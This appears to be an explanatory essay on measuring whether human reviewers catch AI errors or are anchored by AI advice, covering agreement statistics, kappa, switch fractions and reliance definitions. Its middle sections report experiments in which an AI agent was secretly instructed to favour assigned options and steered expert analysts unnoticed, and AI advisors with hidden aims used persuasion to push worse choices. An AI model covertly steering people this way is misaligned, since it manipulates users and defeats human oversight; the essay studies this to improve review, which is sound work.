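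Wright replies that the proof holds the wrong things equal and confuses deciding autonomously with statistical independence. The examples of the four reviewers support both objections. The yielding judge accepts 95% of right answers and the independent judge accepts 80%, so Dellsén's first condition does not hold for these two, although the yielding judge's agreement is still weaker evidence. The judge who struggles with faint bleeds decides alone but still repeats many of the AI's errors.

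Wright values different perspectives as well as autonomy, because both make experts less likely to agree on a mistake. A hospital could apply this by giving the radiologist information that the AI lacks, such as the patient's earlier scans.

### Why correcting for chance does not remove anchoring

Researchers comparing two raters often replace the raw agreement rate with *Cohen's kappa*. This statistic discounts the agreement that would arise by coincidence if each rater gave the same mix of answers as before but ignored the cases:

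*kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (100% − chance agreement)*

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can help detect a careless reviewer who gives every case the same answer. Suppose the AI reports a bleed on 100 of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist signs every scan as clear. They agree on 900 scans, or 90%. But the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

Another radiologist copies the AI's answer every time. She also reports a bleed on 100 scans, so chance agreement is 82% (10% × 10% for bleeds plus 90% × 90% for clear scans). Her actual agreement is 100%, which gives a kappa of 1, the highest possible score. The formula corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that comes from copying.

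Kappa is also a misleading measure of the four reviewers. If the AI and the reviewers each give the two answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.54 for the independent judge, 0.89 for the yielding judge, 0.90 for the checker and 1 for the deferring reviewer. The deferring reviewer gets the highest score despite adding nothing, and the scores for the yielding judge and the checker are still almost the same.

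The underlying problem is the same as with raw agreement. If giving way leaves the reviewer's mix of answers unchanged, then:

*observed kappa = kappa without influence + (1 − kappa without influence) × d*

The correction replaces *h* with another unknown and does not remove *d*. Chance correction is more helpful for judgments people make before they see the AI's answer. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, for example, the 62.5% agreement corresponded to a correlation of only 0.233 between people's own judgments and the AI's recommendations.

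### When agreement is a sign of skill

High agreement can also mean that a reviewer is good at the job. If the AI is right 95% of the time and a person's mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes, the expected agreement rate is:

*agreement = 5% + 90% × the person's accuracy*

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time agrees with the AI in 77% of cases, and one who is right 90% of the time agrees in 86%. The better reviewer agrees more often because both she and the AI are usually right. This pattern holds only when the AI is good. If the AI did no better than a coin toss, reviewers of any skill would agree with it about half the time.

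*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments of how similar faces look with those of face-recognition systems. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 participants took a standard test of face-recognition ability, and the six commercial and open-source systems studied generally agreed most with the highest scorers. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) reports that better recognisers matched the AI's judgments at least 15% more often, depending on the system.

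This finding is a reason not to treat every reviewer who often agrees with an AI as a rubber stamp. A rule that rewarded disagreement could penalise the most skilled people. But Dobolyi and colleagues used a separate test to identify who was skilled, rather than relying on agreement. Agreement also varied between systems, and for some it depended on whether people were comparing Black or white faces. A manager who ranked reviewers by their agreement with one system might partly be measuring how closely they shared its weaknesses.

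Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that an organisation needs to measure how good a person is at the task, just as it would for an AI model. Ordinary reviewers may be much weaker than the best recognisers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, users averaged only about 50% accuracy on the faces they had to match.

Agreement is a less reliable sign of skill when reviewers see the system's decision first. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already made an identity decision about the pair. The labels shifted the volunteers' judgments whether they named a computer or a person. A reviewer who is poor at recognising faces but follows such labels can reach the same agreement rate as a skilled reviewer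 who does not need them.

A reviewer who was right about every case would agree with the AI only when it was right, so skill cannot explain an agreement rate higher than the AI's accuracy. A reviewer with a higher rate has agreed with some of the AI's errors, either by following the AI or by making the same mistakes herself.

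## Testing whether the recommendation moved the reviewer

To find out whether reviewers agreed with the AI because they followed it, an experimenter has to change what the AI recommends and see whether their decisions change too. The experimenter must assign the versions at random, because otherwise the groups that see them may differ in other ways, such as skill or the difficulty of their cases.

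### What an experimenter can vary

| What chance decides | What the comparison measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reviewer sees a recommendation | How much AI advice raises agreement with the AI | Whether the advice itself or a change in effort made the difference |
| Which option the AI recommends | How often the decision depends on the recommendation | Whether following the AI makes decisions better or worse |
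| Whether the recommendation is right | How much the reviewer's performance depends on good advice | How the reviewer would have done with no advice |

Withholding the recommendation from some reviewers measures *h*, the share of cases in which reviewers would have agreed with the AI anyway. The AI still produces an answer for every case, but only one group sees it. Suppose a hospital does this with many reviewers like the yielding judge. Those who work without the AI's answer match it in 77% of cases, and those who see it match it in 94%. Seeing the answer removed about three quarters of the 23 points of disagreement, which matches the judge's *d* of 0.75. The hospital can calculate this without knowing which answers are right.

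If the right answers are known, withholding the recommendation also shows which reviewers do worse with it. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine's advice misleads only weak reviewers.

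Taking the AI away changes how reviewers work as well as what they see. Someone working alone may search a scan harder because nothing else has checked it, or may run out of time. Comparing reviews done with and without the AI therefore measures the overall effect of having AI help, including these changes in how people work.

Randomising which option the AI recommends avoids that problem, because everyone gets AI help and only the recommendation differs. Tversky and Kahneman used the same design when they rigged a wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. No hospital could ethically randomise whether a radiologist sees "no bleed" for a real patient, so this design suits simulated cases and choices with more than one defensible answer.

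### Fifty analysts and a coin

People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used coin flips to test how far experts follow an AI agent on such choices.

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each worked with Claude Code on data about a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate the service's effect and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the cooperative's board had set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% increase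 in productivity.

The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
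| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, describes how the agent received its side through hidden instructions. The instructions also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned side.

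On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

The coin flip makes 50% the right figure to compare this with, even if analysts strongly prefer one option to begin with. Suppose 90% of them would choose yield per hectare on their own. Half of the analysts get an agent that favours yield per hectare, and 90% of that half would match it without any influence. The other half get an agent that favours yield per operating cost, and only 10% of them would match it. The average is 50%. If *q* is the share who would choose a given option on their own, then:

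*agreement without influence = ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = 50%*

The value of *q* cancels out because the coin does not depend on what the analyst thinks. So *h* is 0.5 by design, and the earlier formula gives the pull of the agent:

*0.86 = 0.5 + 0.5 × d, so d = 0.36 ÷ 0.5 = 0.72*

Fifty analysts making four choices each produce 200 decisions. About 100 of those would have matched the agent's option anyway, and analysts chose the agent's option in about 72 of the other 100. So around 42% of the 172 matching decisions matched only because of the agent.

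Herdagdelen and colleagues also calculated the effect directly, by comparing how often analysts chose an option when their agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The gap was 72 percentage points, the same figure as *d*. This is a net effect, so if a few analysts reacted against the agent by choosing the opposite of what it favoured, more than 72% must have followed it.

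An ordinary log with 86% agreement would not have supported this conclusion. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned side. If 80% of analysts had already preferred those options, 86% agreement would mean that analysts followed the recommendation in only 30% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

Many of the analysts who "gave way" probably had no firm opinion to abandon. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, they switched 60% of the time. IT之家 reports that this was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed with them, so only about 7% switched in those cases.

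### How far the result carries

The agent in this study had instructions to favour one side and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An agent that presented both options evenly would probably have had less influence, so 72% is not an estimate of how much AI agents influence reviewers in general.

Ordinary models are not neutral either. The agent chose the same options unprompted in 91% of runs. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that five leading language models gave donation advice in line with their own measured preferences, without being instructed to act on them. But choosing an option when working alone, or favouring a charity in advice to a simulated user, is weaker than pressing one side of an argument on a real analyst for an hour.

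If many teams use a model with the same default preferences, their results may agree for that reason alone. IT之家 reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of this false consensus. A manager who asks a second analyst to repeat the work with the same agent should therefore expect agreement even where different choices would be reasonable.

The study used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. People working in their own field may resist the agent's influence more. In this sample, though, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced it. Registering an analysis plan in advance guards against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but 17 participants had already started when the researchers registered theirs.

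The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. When the agent favoured a recommendation, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make it than when the agent favoured the opposite one. The *p*-value was 0.069, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the agent's preference had no effect. This is above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. With one recommendation from each of 50 people, the study could easily miss a real effect of this size.

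A gap of 17 points corresponds to an agreement rate of about 58%. That rate alone could make the agent's influence look small, because it does not measure the agent's earlier influence on the choices that determined each analyst's estimate. The estimate also had to clear the board's threshold. In a further analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations from the sides the agent had been assigned on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

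A reviewer who sees only the end of a long piece of AI-assisted work may find that each recommendation follows correctly from its estimate and that the code contains no mistakes. She would still miss the agent's influence unless she asked why the analyst had measured yield per hectare.

### When the advice is wrong

The farm study had no wrong answers, so it cannot give a catch rate. Other experimenters randomise whether the advice is right.

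In a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received advice with planted errors from a language model scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who received advice without them. Qazi and colleagues interpreted this as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that it was the ordinary effect of misinformation. On their view, we can learn little about machines in particular from the result, since a wrong opinion from a trusted colleague would presumably lower scores too.

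The objection has force because a lower score does not show whether the physicians followed the model without looking for evidence themselves, or examined the case carefully and found a bad argument convincing. To show that the machine itself made a difference, an experimenter would have to give another group the same faulty advice under a colleague's name. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels naming a person also swayed participants, which supports Zwaan and colleagues, at least for that task.

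The 14-point gap can combine harm from faulty advice with benefit from correct advice, and only a comparison with a group given no advice can separate the two. If physicians would score 75% without advice, 82% with correct advice and 68% with faulty advice, half of the gap would be harm and half would be benefit. If they would instead score 68% without advice, the whole gap would be benefit and the faulty advice would have done no harm.

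The dispute over the name matters less to a hospital that counts on physicians to catch a model's mistakes, because physicians who believed the faulty advice did not stop it, whatever the reason. The cause becomes more important when the hospital chooses a remedy. Training on AI's weaknesses may help if physicians trust machines too readily, but it will do little if they lack the knowledge to recognise a bad argument from any source.

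*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with a randomised trial of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a prompt to pause, that steer behaviour without removing any option.

A trial of this kind has to measure how often reviewers accept right advice as well as wrong advice. Imagine a nudge that makes the yielding judge reject a quarter of the recommendations she would otherwise have accepted, whether right or wrong. She now accepts 71% of right answers instead of 95%, and 60% of wrong ones instead of 80%. Her likelihood ratio is still 1.19, so she is more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She catches 20 of the AI's 50 errors instead of 10, but her final accuracy falls from 91% to 70%.

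### Checking an AI that is usually right

Many experiments on wrong advice use an AI that is wrong far more often than it would be in practice. In a set-up called *consultancy*, researchers have a model argue for the right answer to half of the questions and the wrong answer to the other half. A judge who always accepts the model's answer will score 50%, so deferring looks like a poor strategy, even though it would score 95% with the 95% accurate AI.

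*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people expect the AI to be right. The term refers to the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and they saw its actual answers.

In one experiment, 192 people recruited online answered difficult two-option questions on which the language model GPT-4 was 75% accurate. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct before and after talking to the model. Half of them first had to read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

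Such a remedy can disappoint because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. When an AI is right three times out of four, a one-point loss in the reviewer's accuracy on its right answers cancels a three-point gain on its wrong ones. With the 95% accurate AI, the same loss cancels a 19-point gain. An organisation may still want the remedy if missed errors do much more harm than false overrides.

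A second experiment gave people long answers from the model and let them research the claims online. One group also received guidance from the model on checking those answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone reading a log of the sources they opened would have thought they had checked the answers thoroughly.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model had done better than either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors. But the pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise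 deferred to the model. A team using this strategy can outperform the AI even if the person cannot spot flaws in what the AI writes. The team's advantage shrinks as models learn what only the people knew.

### Whether reviewers notice

Asking reviewers whether the AI influenced them would be far easier than running any of these experiments, but people are unreliable judges of their own anchoring. Requarth describes a study in which researchers manipulated the asking prices in property listings. Experienced estate agents moved towards those prices as much as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the features of the house and their own judgment.

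When asked to justify their choices, only 15% of participants in the farm study mentioned the AI agent in any answer, but 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, and nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned a side.

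The other 85% may still have been aware of the agent's influence. The researchers asked for reasons, and someone convinced by a good argument will naturally give the argument without its source. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. The finding does show that written reasons are a poor guide to who made a choice. An auditor reading the ICO's recommended log of reasons could find a fluent justification for every decision and be unable to tell that the AI had supplied it.

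Satisfaction with the advice is also a poor warning sign. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. People rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some advisors were neutral, and others had a hidden aim of promoting an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. The hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of participants with a neutral advisor called it helpful, compared with 86.8% of those whose advisor had a hidden aim and 78.9% of those whose advisor also used known persuasion tactics.

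Warning people may not help much either. In another experiment that Requarth describes, people wrote essays on disputed topics such as the death penalty while a biased autocomplete tool suggested text. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position even when they were warned beforehand. Most described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced.

### Whether following the AI is a bias

The argument over the word "bias" owes much to an experiment that Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022). They suggested that people who work with an AI often fail to outperform it because its answer anchors them and they stop considering alternatives. In the experiment, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a statistical model. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice examples to match.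 The model was right on only 58% of the 36 test cases, after the researchers had deliberately reversed eight of its predictions.

Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case. Those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence that more time weakens anchoring. Collins points out that the only statistical test reported barely reached significance, and that the researchers had not registered a plan in advance or published their data.

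In a further experiment, a group that worked without the model did better than the assisted groups on cases where the model was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues counted this difference as harm from anchoring. Collins replies that workers could have avoided this harm only by ignoring the model. They had good reason to use it, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and the practice examples had confirmed this. The assisted groups also did much better than the unassisted group on cases where the model was right. Each intervention that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall performance hardly changed.

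Bayes' rule supports Collins here. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time on her own and believes that the model is right 85% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. When they disagree, one of them must be right:

*model right, worker wrong: 85% × 40% = 34% of cases*

*model wrong, worker right: 15% × 60% = 9% of cases*

The model would be right in 34 of every 43 disagreements, or 79%, so she should follow the model every time unless she has evidence to the contrary in a particular case. In this experiment the model was about 60% accurate, so it would have been right in only half of the disagreements. The workers reasoned soundly, but the false claim about the model's accuracy misled them.

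The same defence applies to the analysts in the farm study, who could not have known about the coin. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses that people did without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those they did with it. Unless people were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, some of that gap may have other causes. Still, an analyst who had seen the agent write sound code had some reason to take its advice on methods seriously.

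Other findings are harder to explain as sensible updating. Requarth mentions German legal professionals whose sentencing decisions moved towards the result of a dice roll, which cannot contain information about a defendant. He also describes a 1997 experiment in which people rated their own performance higher after a computer praised them, although the researchers had told them that the praise was unrelated to how well they had done. An experimenter could separate sensible updating from bias by giving everyone the same advice and randomising its stated accuracy. Someone updating sensibly should follow the advice less as its stated accuracy falls, and should ignore it when told that a coin flip produced it, so any influence that remains is bias.

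Sensible deference causes the same problem, though, for an organisation that relies on agreement as a check. Suppose the independent judge starts to see the AI's answers. By the same calculation, the AI is right in 83% of their disagreements, so she does best to give way unless she has special evidence about a case. Giving way every time raises her accuracy from 80% to 95%, but the hospital would have reached 95% without her, and her agreement now has a likelihood ratio of 1.

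Collins's independent judgment can help the hospital find the AI's errors even if she is usually the one who is wrong when they disagree. She could fairly object that her independence is worth little if her disagreement decides the case, but the hospital can use it to choose which scans to recheck. If the hospital records what she would have decided without the AI, it can identify the 230 cases where she differs from it, which include 40 of the AI's 50 errors. Rechecking those cases more thoroughly could find 80% of the errors by re-examining 23% of the scans.

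## Recording the reviewer's own judgment first

Judgment-first review produces the record the hospital would need to find those 230 cases. The radiologist studies a scan without seeing the AI's answer and enters her own, which the software locks. She then sees the AI's answer and keeps or changes hers. The hospital acts on her final answer but also stores her first. Researchers adapted the procedure from older experiments on advice between people, in which a "judge" decides, hears from an "advisor" and decides again.

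### One reviewer's answers before and after

Suppose a reviewer as skilled as the independent judge works through the 1,000 cases this way. On her own she is right in 800, and the AI is right in 950.

| Before she sees the AI's answer | Cases | What she then does | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | Keeps her answer | 760 |
| Only the AI right | 190 | Switches in 171, keeps her answer in 19 | 171 |
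| Only the reviewer right | 40 | Switches in 30, keeps her answer in 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her final answers match the AI's in 971 cases, so an ordinary log would record an agreement rate of 97.1% and an override rate of 2.9%, almost the same as the careful reviewer's. But she catches 10 of the AI's 50 errors, while the careful reviewer caught 28. Her final accuracy is 94.1%, far better than the 80% she would reach alone but slightly worse than the 95% the AI would reach without her.

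The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the AI's answer. Here it is 201 out of 230, or 87%. This is *d* in the formula for the AI's pull. The hospital couldn't get it from an agreement rate, but can now calculate it from the log without knowing which answers are right. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same denominator, because the same 201 switches are only 20% of all 1,000 decisions.

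When the answers are numbers, a reviewer can move part of the way. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)*

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, which would give the pathologist a weight of 2.)

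### Separating good switches from bad ones

A switch fraction of 87% does not show whether the reviewer switched in the right cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the disagreements by who was right:

*relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the reviewer was right*

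The reviewer's relative AI reliance is 171 out of 190, or 0.90, and her relative self-reliance is 10 out of 40, or 0.25. An ideal reviewer would score 1 on both. To calculate these scores, the hospital has to find out who was right, but only in the 230 cases where her first answer differed from the AI's.

The two measures also show why her review leaves the hospital with slightly fewer right decisions than the AI alone. Compared with accepting all of the AI's advice, she gains 10 right decisions by keeping her own judgment and loses 19 by refusing good advice. If she still refused those 19, she would have to keep her judgment in at least 20 of the 40 cases where only she was right to do better than the AI alone.

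Neither measure means much without the other. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 0.7 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.3. The two add up to about 1 for any random switcher, so only the excess over 1 is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad. The reviewer switches in 90% of the cases where she should and 75% of the cases where she shouldn't, so her total is 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

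This check changes how Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment reads. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and could then revise their answer. One group also saw which words had most influenced the AI. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half of them.

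| | Prediction only | Prediction with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative AI reliance** | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| **Total** | 101.5% | 108.4% |
| **Accuracy of first answers** | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| **Accuracy of final answers** | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. But the same participants kept their own answer in about 70% of the cases where the AI was right, so they mostly stuck to their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong. The 71.9% and the roughly 30% of cases where they switched to correct advice add up to 101.5%, which is close to the 100% that random switching would produce.

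The highlighted words may have helped a little. Relative AI reliance rose by nine points, at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), and relative self-reliance hardly fell. People were right only slightly more than half the time on their own, so they had little skill to judge the advice with.

### Why the measures leave out matching answers

All these measures exclude the 770 cases in which the reviewer's first answer already matched the AI's. In such a case, a reviewer who would have followed any AI recommendation and one who would have ignored it both keep their first answer. The record cannot distinguish them, so reliance is undefined. The formula for weight of advice, for instance, divides by zero when the two answers are equal.

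von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, made the same exclusion in a study of 46 people using a disease-screening tool. They point out that a person whose answer matches the AI's may simply hold the same opinion. Schemmer and colleagues also leave out the odd case in which a person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, since the final decision then follows neither of them.

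The exclusion hides some of the errors an auditor most wants to find. In 10 of the 1,000 cases, the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Even with a perfect relative self-reliance of 1, this reviewer would catch only 40 of the AI's 50 errors.

The exclusion also leaves few cases to measure. The reviewer's relative self-reliance of 0.25 is based on only 40 cases, so allowing for chance alone, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. If the AI were 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, the same reviewer would be the only one right in about 8 cases per 1,000. As the AI becomes more accurate, the hospital therefore has to wait longer to find out whether reviewers keep their correct judgments when the AI is wrong.

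### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A reviewer can lose accuracy because she follows the AI too often or too rarely, or because she follows it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues, who measure losses in payoffs, separate these two causes. Their *reliance level* is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. With two options, this equals the switch fraction of 87%.

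The method compares the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. It limits this decision-maker to the number of switches the real person made. The table below applies the method to the running example, using accuracy as the payoff and assuming that the scan always contains enough information to settle who is right.

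| | Right decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with any number of switches | 990 | 99.0% |
| Best result with 201 switches | 979 | 97.9% |
| AI alone | 950 | 95.0% |
| The reviewer | 941 | 94.1% |

With 201 switches, even a perfect judge has to switch wrongly 11 times, because the AI is right in only 190 of the disagreements. The resulting 1.1 points are the *reliance loss*. The other 3.8 points, from 97.9% down to 94.1%, are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a person and an AI together could gain over the better of the two alone, which is 4 points here, giving about 0.28 and 0.95.

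On these figures, the reviewer mainly needs help recognising which recommendations are wrong. Telling her to trust the AI less would address a smaller problem.

The method also resolves a contradiction in how reliance is usually described. The reviewer does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more, but her most common mistake is giving up a right answer for a wrong one, which suggests that she follows it too much. According to Guo and colleagues, this contradiction appears regularly in published experiments because the usual definition of over-reliance includes every AI error a person accepts, even if the person could not have known better.

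Whether the reviewer's 87% reliance level is too high or too low depends on how much a competent person could tell from the scans. If the scans always show the right answer, the ideal level is 190 out of 230, or 83%, and hers is slightly too high. If they show almost nothing, she should switch every time, because the AI is right in 83% of disagreements, and her level is too low. She was right in only 10 of the 29 cases where she kept her own answer. An auditor therefore needs some idea of what a competent person could have seen in the case before calling a reliance level too high or too low.

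Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

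In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. A poor team result in such an experiment is not evidence of poor judgment about when to follow the AI. These estimates depend on approximating what a rational person could have inferred from each case. The main analysis used an optimistic approximation, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one.

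### Three definitions of over-reliance

Published figures on reliance are hard to compare because researchers define the basic terms differently. Raees and Papangelis found three definitions among their 22 studies.

Ten studies used the *traditional* definition, which depends only on the AI's answer and the final decision. Another ten used the *appropriateness* definition of Schemmer and colleagues, which also requires a first answer from the reviewer. The remaining two used the *dominance* definition of Cabitza and colleagues, which depends on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The table shows how each definition labels the reviewer's 1,000 decisions.

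| Decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, keeps her answer | 760 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Only the AI right, switches | 171 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Only the AI right, keeps her answer | 19 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
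| Only the reviewer right, keeps her answer | 10 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Only the reviewer right, switches | 30 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Both wrong, keeps her answer | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The definitions differ most clearly in the bottom row, where the radiologist and the AI miss the same bleed and she keeps her answer. Under the traditional definition, she has over-relied on the AI, although it may have had no effect on her. The appropriateness definition excludes the case, and the dominance definition counts it as harmful reliance.

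The same reviewer's decisions can produce different published over-reliance rates, depending on the definition. Under the traditional definition, 40 of the 50 decisions on wrong recommendations were over-reliant, or 80%. Under the appropriateness definition, 30 of the 40 decisions in cases where only the reviewer was right were over-reliant, or 75%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides those 30 by all 230 first disagreements, giving 13%.

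The traditional count is the most useful for a hospital that wants to know how many errors get past its reviewers, because a missed bleed harms the patient whether or not the AI caused the radiologist to miss it. To find out whether the AI is misleading her, the hospital needs the answers she gave before seeing the AI's.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or online workers, and seven studies simulated the AI's advice. About half of the studies acknowledged the problem of recruiting lay people for tasks outside their expertise. The rates in these studies are therefore a weak guide to how a radiologist or loan officer would behave.

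### Whether answering first improves decisions

Many researchers use judgment-first review to reduce anchoring as well as to measure it. Someone who has already examined the case and committed to an answer should find it easier to notice that the AI is wrong. Requiring a first answer is one of the *cognitive forcing* techniques, which make people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that have improved reliance in experiments. Direct comparisons with recommendation-first review are less encouraging.

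In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the case, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning that how often they followed the AI was closer to the ideal. They also had a slightly higher discrimination loss, so answering first did not necessarily help them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

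*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that saves the reviewer some time. In one experiment, 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. For some pairs, they immediately saw the prediction of an AI that was 92.5% accurate. For others, they answered first, and the software showed the AI's prediction only if it differed from their answer.

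When such a contradiction arose, people kept their answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong and 41% of the time when it was right. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative self-reliance was 0.84 and relative AI reliance was 0.59. The total of 1.43 is well above what random switching would give, so these participants told good advice from bad much better than the people judging hotel reviews.

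Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. They base this partly on the finding that people agreed less often with advice they saw after answering. But in that condition, only people who had just disagreed with the AI saw its advice, so we would expect lower agreement even if the delay had no effect on their attitude to the advice. Counting all decisions gives a different result.

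| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong answer they saw | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Matched a wrong answer they never saw | None | 1.92% |
| **Wrong decisions in total** | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People who answered first rejected fewer right answers overall, so by this measure under-reliance fell. But their final decisions matched the AI's wrong answers more often, in 2.82% of all decisions compared with 2.12%. In the terms of the running example, the false override rate fell from about 6.0% to 4.3%, and the catch rate from about 72% to 62%. An organisation that employs reviewers to stop errors might reasonably prefer to show the advice at once.

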